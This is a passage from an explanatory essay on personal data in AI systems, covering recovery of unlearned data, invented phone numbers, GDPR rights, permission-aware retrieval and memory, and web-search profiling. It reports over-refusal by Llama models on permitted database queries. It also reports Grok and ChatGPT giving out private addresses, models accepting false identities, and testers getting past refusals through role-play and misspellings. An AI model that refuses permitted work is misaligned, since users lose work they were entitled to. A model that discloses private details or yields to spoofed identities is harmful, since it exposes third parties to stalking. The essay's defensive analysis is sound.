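This requires the model's scores for individual tokens, which a patient typing questions into a chatbot can't see but anyone who downloads an open model can. Hu and colleagues argue that auditors should examine these scores too, because a model's replies can't show whether a fact has been removed or only suppressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing a reply. These can still contain information that the reply leaves out.

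Rewording a question can recover forgotten information without any of this access. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), several earlier studies did this by rephrasing questions, translating them or adding adversarial instructions. The same changes get past system-prompt rules. An unlearning test that asks every question in its original wording will therefore make the method look more effective than it is.

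Further training brings facts back more reliably. In PrivUn, Chen and colleagues tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages that a US regulator made public after the energy company collapsed. They tried to recover the details by asking directly, by including a few examples in the question, and by training the model again. Most methods changed mainly the last layers of the model and left earlier ones nearly intact, so a little training brought the details back. The researchers also developed two improved strategies, one for choosing which data to unlearn and one for changing several layers at once, but further training still recovered 32.19% and 30.39% of the details, respectively.

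Attackers don't need a copy of the model's weights to try to recover forgotten data. Some providers let customers train a closed model on their own examples through an API, and Chen and colleagues consider this a realistic way to recover it. Getting one nurse's old phone number this way would take a lot of effort, but an attacker who wants many people's details could recover them together.

*BLUR* (2025) found that training on harmless text could partly reverse unlearning, especially if the text overlapped with the unlearned material. An operator that trains a model on its own customer emails could therefore bring back personal details that the provider had made it unlearn, without knowing that the model had ever contained them.

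How much removed knowledge an attacker can recover through further training depends heavily on the removal method and the training material. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested dangerous knowledge rather than personal details, using questions that a model could guess correctly 35% of the time. Most methods brought accuracy below 40%, but it rose above 45% after one round of training on similar but different material and to around 50% after five rounds. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40% throughout.

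*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most encouraging results. Models were made to forget lesser-known facts on five topics, retrained on two of the topics, and asked 60 questions about the other three. With the paper's own method, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 retraining steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. An earlier method designed to resist retraining did much worse, with the model's score on questions about forgotten facts rising to 58%. So unlearning can be made much harder to reverse, at least when the attacker doesn't have the forgotten facts to train on.

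Results are worse when the attacker has the forgotten facts and can retrain the model on them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models quickly relearned forgotten facts after several common unlearning methods. Its own method slowed relearning but still fell short of a model that had never seen the data. *BLADE* (2026) leaked almost nothing before retraining but was still weakened by the same attack. For personal data this test is partly artificial, since someone who can train a model on a person's details already has them. An attacker who trains on the details they know to recover those they don't is more worrying. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests for this by retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and checking whether the rest return.

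Most of these experiments used small models, and many used facts that the researchers had recently taught the model. A number that a large model learned from several web pages may be harder to remove, because the developer has to find each version of it. PrivUn found that making a model forget one person's details also weakened its recall of some other people's. Whose details were affected had almost no correlation with who had emailed whom (−0.04), but correlated strongly with how similarly two details would change the model's weights (0.73). This suggests that a developer can't use a person's email contacts to predict whose details will also be affected.

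If a provider keeps its model's weights private, unlearning can still make the model less likely to reveal a fact in response to an ordinary question. But even after unlearning, the provider can't promise Mara that her number is gone from the model.

### Phone numbers that may never have been in the data

Everything so far assumes that the number was in the training data. In May 2026, in the MIT Technology Review article that prompted Matt Novak's test, Eileen Guo reported that Gemini had given out an Israeli software engineer's personal number as the customer support number for PayBox, a payment app. People wrote to him, although he didn't work for PayBox. Gemini's reply was factually wrong, but it still disclosed his personal number.

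*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish case from November 2026. Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from people trying to reach businesses. An angry customer seeking a refund from an online pharmacy sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others asked about a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes and where to take a car for cleaning. Most of the chatbot replies he could trace came from Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

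Fernando's privacy suffered, and so did other people's. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent him a question about a gynecological treatment, along with her name and profile photo.

Nobody has established where the number came from. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the assistants may have picked it up from pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it without such a source. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that Google also gave hallucination (a model making up false information) as a possible cause, and that an ordinary Google search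 for the number found nothing.

The repetition looks like evidence of memorisation, because Spain has over 100 million possible mobile numbers and a model choosing evenly among them would almost never pick the same one twice. But Hernández-Orallo points out that when models invent a number, some sequences of digits come up far more often than others. The ChatGPT case somewhat supports Petrini's view, since there is no obvious reason for different companies' models to favour the same sequences. It isn't conclusive, because the two companies train on much of the same text. If the number came from a live web search, it may not have been in either model's weights.

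How a developer could remove the number depends on whether the models memorised it or generated it. If they memorised it from an old business directory, the developer could delete the page and retrain, or attempt unlearning. If they generated it, no training record contains it, so there is nothing to delete. Differential privacy wouldn't help in that case either, because it limits how much any one record can influence the model, and the number would appear with or without a record about Fernando.

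A developer could still train the model to avoid his number. But if the model keeps inventing numbers for shops, it will produce another likely sequence instead, and with tens of millions of Spanish mobile lines in use, that number may well belong to someone too. The more useful fix is for the assistant to give a business number only when it has found it on the business's own page, and otherwise to tell the user that it doesn't have the number.

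### What the affected person can ask for

Petrini told El País that Fernando could ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR lets people ask a company what data it holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected, object to its use and, on certain grounds, have it erased, even if they have never used the company's products. A company normally has one month to reply, with up to two more for complex requests.

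These rights all have limits. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. A person can object when a company's legal basis for using the data is its own "legitimate interests", as is common for training on web pages. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. A private nurse's phone number should be an easy case, since a provider would struggle to justify keeping it in the model.

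Since 2023, OpenAI has had a form that people can use to ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has asked for evidence, such as the questions that lead ChatGPT to reveal the data, and it weighs requests against the public's interest in the information. Where the law gives them the right, people can object to Google's use of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's replies. Both procedures mostly concern what the assistant tells people. A company can meet such a request by filtering replies, and the person who made it has little chance of finding out whether the model's weights have changed.

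Anthropic accepts requests from people without an account and may ask them to prove who they are. It promises to make a reasonable effort to correct false information in Claude's replies, but warns that this may not always be possible because the models are so complex. It describes the right to deletion as covering data "collected from you". Read literally, that wording excludes Mara's number, which a crawler would have collected from the choir's website. The GDPR's right to erasure, however, covers data *about* a person wherever the company got it. Mara could also use the right to object, which Anthropic describes without the words "collected from you".

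To fulfill a correction request, a company must be able to find the error and change it. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about OpenAI to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about him, which would also have hidden accurate information. The complaint went to Ireland's regulator, which was still handling it in March 2025. That month, noyb filed another complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children, in a story that included true details such as his home town. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

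Whether that matters legally depends on whether the weights themselves contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion saying that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Hu and colleagues' results are a problem for any company that releases a model's weights and claims to meet this standard through unlearning, because it is hard to call the chance of extraction insignificant when anyone can download the model and recover most of the forgotten postcodes. The Board also said that regulators can order a company to delete unlawfully used training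 data, or even the model.

France's regulator, the CNIL, took a more practical approach in recommendations from February 2025. It says that if a model contains a person's data and the company still has the training data, the company should honour an erasure request by retraining the model. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the model's replies, as long as the company can show that they are effective and robust. It prefers filters that apply general rules against producing personal data to filters that rely on a list of people who have complained. A general rule makes sense in Fernando's case too, because blocking unverified phone numbers would also protect the next person whose number the model makes up. The recommendations explain how the CNIL reads the law and don't bind courts or other countries' regulators.

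*La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports on a doctor whom Google's AI search mode accused of a crime that another person had committed. A German court held Google responsible for the answer, in the country's second ruling to treat such answers as the company's own statements. On that reasoning, a person harmed by a false claim wouldn't have to show whether it came from the weights, came from a web page or had no source. This would help people in Fernando's position, although a wrong phone number is much less serious than a false accusation of a crime. It would help Mara less, because her old number really was hers.

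## Access controls on documents, records and memory

Mara's current home number and diagnosis are stored in the clinic's staff records rather than in the model, so the clinic can protect them by controlling which records its software puts into the context window.

A model's reply can't depend on a fact that is in neither its weights nor its context window. Without Mara's record, the model would write the same reply whether her number ended in 7 or 8, however the patient worded the question. The same is true if a patient types in a number and asks whether it is Mara's. A model without her record may still answer "yes", but it would be just as likely to say so about a wrong number, so the patient learns nothing from the answer, although he may think he has.

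A privacy instruction in the prompt has little effect at this stage, as the PrivacyBench results showed.

### Filtering before the model reads anything

The clinic's software first identifies the user by their login, not by what they say in the conversation. *Extending ResourceLink* (2025), which describes ways to connect models to company databases, recommends sending an access token with each request to show which organisation the user belongs to and what they may open. A patient who claims to be Mara's manager still has a patient's token, so the claim doesn't give them access to any more records. Someone without an account can get only the information the clinic gives the public.

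The clinic also has to attach permissions to its data. Retrieval systems usually split documents into passages, and each passage needs a label that shows who may see it. A staff record needs a label on every field, because some people who may see Mara's work extension should not see her diagnosis. When a policy changes, the clinic has to rewrite the label on every passage it affects. For the most sensitive material, Darapaneni and colleagues use a physically separate store.

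The software then removes everything the user isn't allowed to see and searches only what is left. The order matters because most systems search by similarity. A program converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This comparison doesn't take permission into account, so Mara's record is the best match for a question about her illness no matter who asks. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a system shared by several organisations and found that searches without a permission check leaked other organisations' data in 98% to 100% of attempts.

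Programmers can easily forget such a check. An assistant may have separate tools for rotas, extensions and appointments, each of which reads several tables. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that the number of places to forget the check grows with the number of tools multiplied by the number of tables. Ten tools and twelve tables give up to 120 places, and a missing check produces no error message. It is safer to put the check in the database and let the assistant's account open only restricted views of the tables, so that a badly written tool cannot read anything outside those views.

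In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested a single database that held both the search index and the permissions, and found that it eliminated leakage between customers in a test with 50,000 documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, reports that the database cut leakage from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A fault that leaks on 0.2% of queries has about an 82% chance of going undetected in a test of 100 queries ($0.998^{100}$).

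The next step is data minimisation, which means passing on only the fields the task needs. A patient who wants to ring Mara at work needs her name and extension, so the software leaves out the rest of her record, including fields the patient would be allowed to see. Even a field's name can disclose something. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) proposes showing an assistant that writes database queries only the tables and columns open to the user's role.

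Finally, the software logs what it passes to the model. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a design for assistants with memory that saves the exact text sent to the model, along with the reason for admitting each item. The clinic could use such a log to check whether Mara's number ever reached the model during a patient's session, without judging any replies. The log would also contain personal information, so it would need its own access controls.

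### Problems with filtering after the search

Many systems search everything first and then remove the passages the user may not see. This is easier to build, but the filter is the only thing keeping those passages from the model. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which this order of steps exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If the search returns the five closest passages and the patient may see none of them, the model receives no passages, even if the sixth contained the work extension.

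Hidden data can affect search results even when the filter works. Suppose the search covers Mara's whole record, and the software deletes her home number and diagnosis before passing the record on. A patient who enters the number will still get Mara's name, job and extension, because her record is the closest match, and will learn that the number is hers. "Who is off for chemotherapy?" can bring up her name in the same way, because her diagnosis, lymphoma, is close in meaning to "chemotherapy". The clinic therefore has to leave both fields out of the index used for patients' questions.

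Some databases have a subtler version of this problem. To save time, PostgreSQL may run certain queries over every row and apply the permission rule afterwards. The user receives no forbidden rows, but the query takes slightly longer when it has to remove some. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, used these delays to reconstruct entire hidden records. They also recovered words and some approximate text from the relevance scores in two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. "Zero leakage" in a test like Budigi and Sirigiri's therefore means only that the system returned no forbidden documents.

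An attacker needs to send precise queries and measure small differences in the results, which a patient typing into a chatbot can rarely do. An analyst with direct access to the database can do this more easily. A separate store for diagnoses avoids the problem, because other users' queries never run on it.

### Leaving access decisions to the model

An operator could instead give the model both the records and the access rules, and rely on it to apply the rules. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested this in *ACCESS DENIED INC* with an invented company of 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained the record in question, five other employees' records and two rules: employees may see their own data, and the only others who may see it are their supervisor and the personnel department. Seven models each answered three sets of 3,500 questions about details such as salary, age and marital status.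 Some questions included a false identity for the person asking, in a format that imitated the system prompt.

The table shows results for four of these models. The last three rows come from a follow-up study, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026). It used a new set of invented employees, so comparisons between the two studies are rough.

| Model | Authorised requests answered | Unauthorised requests refused | Supervisors' requests answered | Requests with a false identity refused |
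|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 24.1% | 94.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1% | 10.1% | 82.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.8% | 50.6% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 14.5% | 92.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 97.3% | 56.7% | 88.7% | 33.9% |

A refusal counted only if it used the exact wording the prompt required, so some of the failures are badly formatted or invented answers rather than leaks. Still, the best model correctly refused only about two-thirds of unauthorised requests. Training helped Qwen3-8B a great deal but lowered its score on a general reasoning test from 76.9% to 67.6%.

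These models are all small or old, and a current large model would probably do better. But a database would apply these two rules without error, and Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar acknowledge that ordinary access controls could handle such a simple table. They want models to learn access rules in addition to those controls, rather than as a replacement, because many real documents mix public and sensitive facts.

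In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) tested how often models that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries, refuse when they shouldn't. They built 319 databases from public health datasets, added invented names, contact details and sensitive attributes, and generated fifteen questions for each. They treated every refusal as over-refusal because running a query already requires permission to see the results. They counted a question as refused if the model refused it in any of five attempts, which raises the reported rates.

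Llama-2 refused up to 97% of questions when the system prompt stressed safety and ethics. With that prompt, it also refused up to 58% of questions that involved no personal information, such as how many patients the hospital had admitted that day, apparently because the database had sensitive columns. Llama-3 refused at most 18% of the most sensitive questions, and Llama-3.1 at most 9%. Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1% throughout. The study didn't measure leakage, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell who is entitled to an answer.

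Sullutrone and colleagues also tried telling the models, truthfully, that they had permission to use the data. Among the Llama models, this more than doubled refusals in almost every setting, perhaps because the models treated the statement as an attempt to get round their safeguards. Models in the Access Denied Inc tests often made the opposite mistake, accepting false claims about who was asking. If the clinic's database checks permissions itself, the model doesn't have to judge such claims. It can write the query, and the database will return only what the user may see.

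### Mara's record and the six questions

Suppose an outside caller may learn Mara's name, job and work extension. A colleague may also see her working days. Her manager may see all of this and, to arrange cover, her home number. Only the personnel officer may see the reason for her absence.

The table shows what protects Mara when the caller or the colleague asks the six questions.

| Type of question | Control that protects Mara | How it can fail |
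|---|---|---|
| Direct | Permission on the home-number field | The field has the wrong label |
| Paraphrase | The same permission, which doesn't depend on the wording | The same |
| False claim of authority | Identity taken from the login | Someone uses the manager's account |
| Confirmation | Permission on the home-number field, so the model can only guess | The user believes the guess |
| Reverse lookup | A search index without home numbers | The search covers the full record |
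| Indirect | A search index without reasons for absence | Another document mentions her treatment |

These controls don't stop the manager from misusing the number, for example by giving it to a patient or ringing Mara about a private quarrel. In the terms of contextual integrity, the software has checked the recipient but not the condition on which she receives the number. Few researchers have studied this problem, and only 16 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed covered attacks by authorised users.

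The clinic could come closer to meeting the condition by releasing the number only when one of Mara's shifts needs cover, or by having the software place the call without displaying the number. A log would show that the manager looked it up on a day when no shift was open, but this would help only if somebody read the log, and only after the lookup.

### A separate component that selects the data

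Fixed permissions work well for a staff table with a few roles. A personal assistant that books restaurants and fills in medical forms needs different data for each task, and nobody could write a rule for every combination of task and data. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) use a separate model, the minimiser, which reads the user's task and all of the user's data and selects what the task requires. Another model then talks to the outsider, such as a restaurant, using only that selection. The minimiser never sees the outsider's messages, so the outsider can't get it to release more by inventing an emergency.

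Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on invented profiles with 26 fields each, in tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. An ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the information it should have withheld when the outsider asked plainly. That share fell to 45.2% after a single message in which the outsider invented circumstances to justify the request. An assistant with the minimiser withheld 96.7% under the same attack. Without an attack, however, it shared 88.7% of the information the task needed, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary assistant.

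Protection under attack fell to 84.2% on a harder set of questions with free-form answers. The minimiser also depends on a clear task description. When it received only a general area, such as health or scheduling, protection without any attack dropped from 96.8% to 68.6%. The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably select data better, but a vague description gives any model little information about which data the task requires.

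The profiles contained the user's own data, so the design needs some changes to cover third parties. Bagdasarian and colleagues let the assistant ask the user to approve an extra field, but a user who approved the release of a sister's diagnosis would be approving the release of someone else's information. At the clinic, the patient who might want Mara's number also describes the task, so he could invent an emergency in that description to get the number if the minimiser relied on it. The clinic would have to define the tasks itself, such as booking an appointment or reaching a member of staff, and decide which fields each one needs.

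### Saved memory

An assistant's saved memory also needs access controls, but no personnel officer sorts what it contains. Suppose Jonas asks his assistant to help him plan lifts to the hospital for his sister Mara, and it saves a note that she has chemotherapy on Tuesdays. A month later, he asks it to write to his landlord about late rent. The note may be in the context window, and the assistant could disclose Mara's treatment to the landlord as an excuse.

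*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on tasks like this. The researchers generated ten user profiles, with an average of 147 facts each, and about 46 tasks per profile, such as writing to a landlord, a bank or a doctor. GPT-5 judged which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to reveal, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. The researchers kept only the judgments on which all three viewpoints agreed. Each model attempted every task five times, and its violation rate is the share of facts it revealed at least once in a task where it shouldn't have.

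| Model | Violation rate | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task. After 40 tasks, it rose to 9.6% with one attempt at each task and 25.1% with five. The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. In one case, a message to an employer's benefits office about a change in family circumstances included the case number of the user's divorce. With stricter privacy prompts, GPT-5 committed fewer violations but also left out more of the facts that the tasks required.

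Another experiment supports filtering memory before the model reads it. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts that the messages included stayed the same. Filtering out the inappropriate facts should therefore reduce leaks without making the messages less useful, provided the software can identify them.

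The facts were about the user, so these rates don't directly measure leaks about third parties, although a fact about a divorce also concerns the other spouse. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and the published version lacks a large part of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

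According to Liu's *Authorization Before Context*, developer tools for giving assistants memory, such as LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta, can keep a separate store for each user, agent or session. But sorting memories by user doesn't separate what a user told the assistant privately from what they said in a family group chat. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which people run on their own computers, keep one store for all conversations and limit who may talk to the assistant.

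Liu proposes labelling each memory with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If $A$ is that group and $V$ is the group taking part in the current conversation, the software admits the memory only if

$$V\subseteq A.$$

Jonas mentioned Mara's chemotherapy when he was alone with the assistant. If he and an aunt are now in a group chat with it, the software leaves the note out because the aunt wasn't in the original chat. If Mara and Jonas had discussed her treatment together in an earlier chat with the assistant, the software could include that note when the two of them talk with it again, but not when the aunt joins. When the software can't determine who is present, it includes only public information.

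No forbidden facts entered the context window in 79 invented scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule and doesn't measure resistance to real attacks. The rule also covers only people in the conversation. Jonas is the only participant when he asks for a letter to his landlord, so the software lets the note about Mara into the context window. A developer could close this gap by counting the recipient of a letter as a participant. Mara would still have no say over what Jonas tells the assistant or what it tells him.

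Summaries are harder to control because they can combine facts from several conversations. Information-flow tracking carries the access labels of the sources over to the summary, so only people who may see every source may see the summary. If the assistant combines a rota that all staff may read with a sickness record that only the personnel officer may read, only the officer may read the summary. This requires a record of each summary's sources. Labels also become stricter as sources are added, so almost nobody may be allowed to read a long-running summary. Liu's system doesn't record sources for some of its summaries, so it withholds those from everyone except the assistant's owner.

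A memory system can also appear to protect privacy because its search is poor. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants withheld an owner's protected facts from people who shouldn't have them. When they did, it was mostly because they hadn't found the fact, not because they had applied a permission. With one common search method, the conversation containing the protected fact was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 questions. Improving the search in such a system could increase leakage even if no privacy setting changed.

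### Where permissions fall short

Access controls depend on accurate labels. If Mara moves to another team and nobody updates the records, her old manager can still get her home number. Budigi and Sirigiri trace many such errors to systems that keep documents in one database and permissions in another, because the two can stop matching. Liu and colleagues report that one group of retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were wrong. Using AI to work out permissions doesn't necessarily help. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, an AI filter scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

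A correctly labelled document can still contain a fact about someone else that its label doesn't cover. Suppose Mara's colleague Jo writes in a holiday request that she can work next week after all, because Mara starts chemotherapy on Monday. The software files the request under Jo's name and lets her whole team read it. Sharing the request would disclose Mara's illness, but the team couldn't see Jo's dates if it were withheld. The clinic could have a model find and remove such remarks when documents arrive, but in IDP-Bench's tests, models often overlooked the other people in shared data.

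Totals can reveal individuals too. Suppose the six nurses on Mara's team took 71 days of sick leave between them, and the five who work in the day clinic took 12. Anyone who knows that Mara is the sixth can work out that she took 59. A rule against totals for fewer than five people would allow both figures. Adding random noise, as in differential privacy, would hide the exact difference but make every total less accurate.

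Sometimes the facts a person may see are enough for a good guess. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues prove that access rules can't prevent this. If $s$ is the protected fact and $x$ is what the person may see, someone who always picks the likeliest value will be right with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_t \Pr(s=t\mid x)\right].$$

If eight of the ten nurses at Mara's grade earn the same salary, a colleague who knows her grade and guesses that she earns it too has an 80% chance of being right. Hiding the salary field doesn't change this, and the clinic could lower that chance only by hiding her grade as well.

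Some tasks require the protected fact. To write to Mara's insurer, the personnel officer's assistant needs her diagnosis, and after that only the model's judgment keeps it out of other messages. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues tested workplace assistants that had to pass on essential information while leaving out sensitive details from the same material. The models disclosed something they shouldn't have in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. If the officer also wants to tell the team when Mara will be back, the clinic's software can treat that as a separate task and give the model only her name and return date.

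## Limits on web search about private people

The clinic can restrict access to Mara's staff record, but her home number is on an old choir flyer online. If the clinic's assistant could search the web, it might find the flyer and repeat the number to anyone who asked. An access check wouldn't prevent this, because the page is public. Unlearning wouldn't either, because the assistant would get the number from the page when asked, not from its training.

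The flyer is public, but until now it has been hard to find. Someone looking for Mara would have to learn that she once ran a choir, find the page and work out that the choir leader and the nurse are the same person. An assistant might do all this in seconds for a user who typed only her name.

### The effort that used to protect people

In 1989, the US Supreme Court recognised that the effort of gathering scattered records protects privacy. It let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, although much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations. The Court reasoned that a single computerised summary is very different from records that someone would have to search for around the country.

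Sherman (2026), a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, makes a similar argument about home addresses in *Dear Chatbots*. Finding someone's address in paper records requires knowing roughly where they live, visiting a government office, completing the paperwork and perhaps waiting. Some data brokers, companies that collect and sell people's details, copy such records onto people-search websites, where a name and a few dollars are often enough to get the address. Sherman points out that abusers have used these sites for decades to find, assault and even murder people. A chatbot that reads the sites for the user removes most of the remaining work.

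An assistant can also combine details that do little harm separately. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) studies doxxing, the publication of someone's private details, in mainland China. Its participants didn't regard the reappearance of an old post by itself as doxxing. The harm came when someone connected the post to a name or contact details, so that a hostile audience knew whom to target.

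In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how cheap such profiles have become. They built a program that uses a language model to search repeatedly for information about one person, and ran it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Given only a name and an affiliation, the program found an average of 96 facts per person using Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 93% of the facts were correct, and each profile cost less than $3. Human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct.

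Scientists leave more traces online than most people, but the program also worked on 30 volunteers with more varied occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct. It worked out one volunteer's weekly travel routine and the location of the family home from posts about cafés and restaurants, though no single page contained either fact.

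One objection to these limits is that a determined stalker can already use a search engine, as Sherman acknowledges. Someone willing to spend an afternoon looking for Mara would probably find the flyer without an assistant. The limits are more likely to stop people who want details on hundreds of targets, and people who wouldn't spend an afternoon searching for one, such as a patient who is briefly angry.

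### Two cases from the University of Washington

Eileen Guo's May 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, which also reported the PayBox case, describes two cases from the University of Washington. In one, Gemini gave out a researcher's phone number. The number was already in ordinary search results, but few people would have come across it there.

Google could have prevented the disclosure by having Gemini decline to search for a private number, or search for the researcher's office details instead. It could also have removed phone numbers from the results before the model read them. Excluding people-search sites would probably not have helped, because the number was in ordinary search results. Once the number was in the context window, only the model's training, a system-prompt rule or a filter on the reply could have kept it from the user.

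In the other case, ChatGPT first replied that a professor's details were unavailable. It then offered to search more deeply, and that search found the professor's home address in property records. The user didn't have to reword the request or invent a story.

The best time to stop was before that offer. ChatGPT treated the request as a question of whether it could find the address, but under OpenAI's Model Spec it should decline to give out private details even if they are online. After the offer, the software could still have excluded property records or removed the address from the page.

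These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab says Guo's article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The lab described this work as ongoing in May 2026.

### Grok and home addresses

Grok had done worse in a December 2025 test by the technology site Futurism, which Dupré describes in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Futurism gave Grok's free web version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses without giving a reason. Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four work addresses. It flatly refused only once, and it often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude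 declined similar requests.

In about a dozen cases, Grok gave details of the wrong people, often people with similar names. Such mistakes could send a stalker to a stranger's door. Web search doesn't eliminate them. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which web-searching agents collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

xAI, the company behind Grok, didn't respond to Futurism, and it is unclear what it changed afterwards. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly disclosed a performer's legal name and date of birth in February 2026 without being asked for them. In May, it refused to give Matt Novak his own phone number.

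xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat. But the card gives no separate result for personal information, and the only input filters it describes are for chemical and biological topics. xAI trains the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law. A bare request for an address shows no such intent, so a model could follow this policy and still disclose the address. The safety areas listed in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, don't include privacy either, although its general refusal tests might cover some such requests.

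### Refusing or rewriting the search

The earliest control is for the assistant to refuse before it searches. Chen and colleagues tested how often assistants refused to compile profiles of the 30 scientists. The table shows the results for five model families.

| Model | No web search | Web search | Web search with reasoning | Deep research product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
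| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | Not tested | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The models refused most often when they had the least to disclose. None of the facts GPT-4o gave without web search were correct, but with search 71% were, and it refused nobody. These models are now old, but the same Gemini model refused every request in one product and none in another, which suggests that the way a provider sets up a product can matter more than the model. Refusing every request would also block useful ones, since a conference organiser might want a summary of a speaker's career.

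OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes privacy safeguards for a ChatGPT feature that runs many searches and writes a report. OpenAI updated its personal-data policies, created new training data and tests, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. In OpenAI's test of 200 machine-generated requests, the finished product scored 0.98 out of 1, while a "rails free" version, which presumably lacked some of the safeguards, scored 0.78. If the score is the share of requests handled correctly, the finished product failed on 4 requests and the other version on 44. Outside testers, whose areas included privacy, still got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings.

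OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the agent should not do online research to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to remain private, a broader rule than a ban on giving out addresses. The agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks in one test. In a second test, which used harder conversations resembling real use, its replies about personal data were acceptable 93.2% of the time. The second test doesn't measure how often the agent refuses legitimate requests.

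An assistant that refuses to give out an address may still help someone find it. When Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone, all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described such sites only in general terms, but listed ten when he asked for them.

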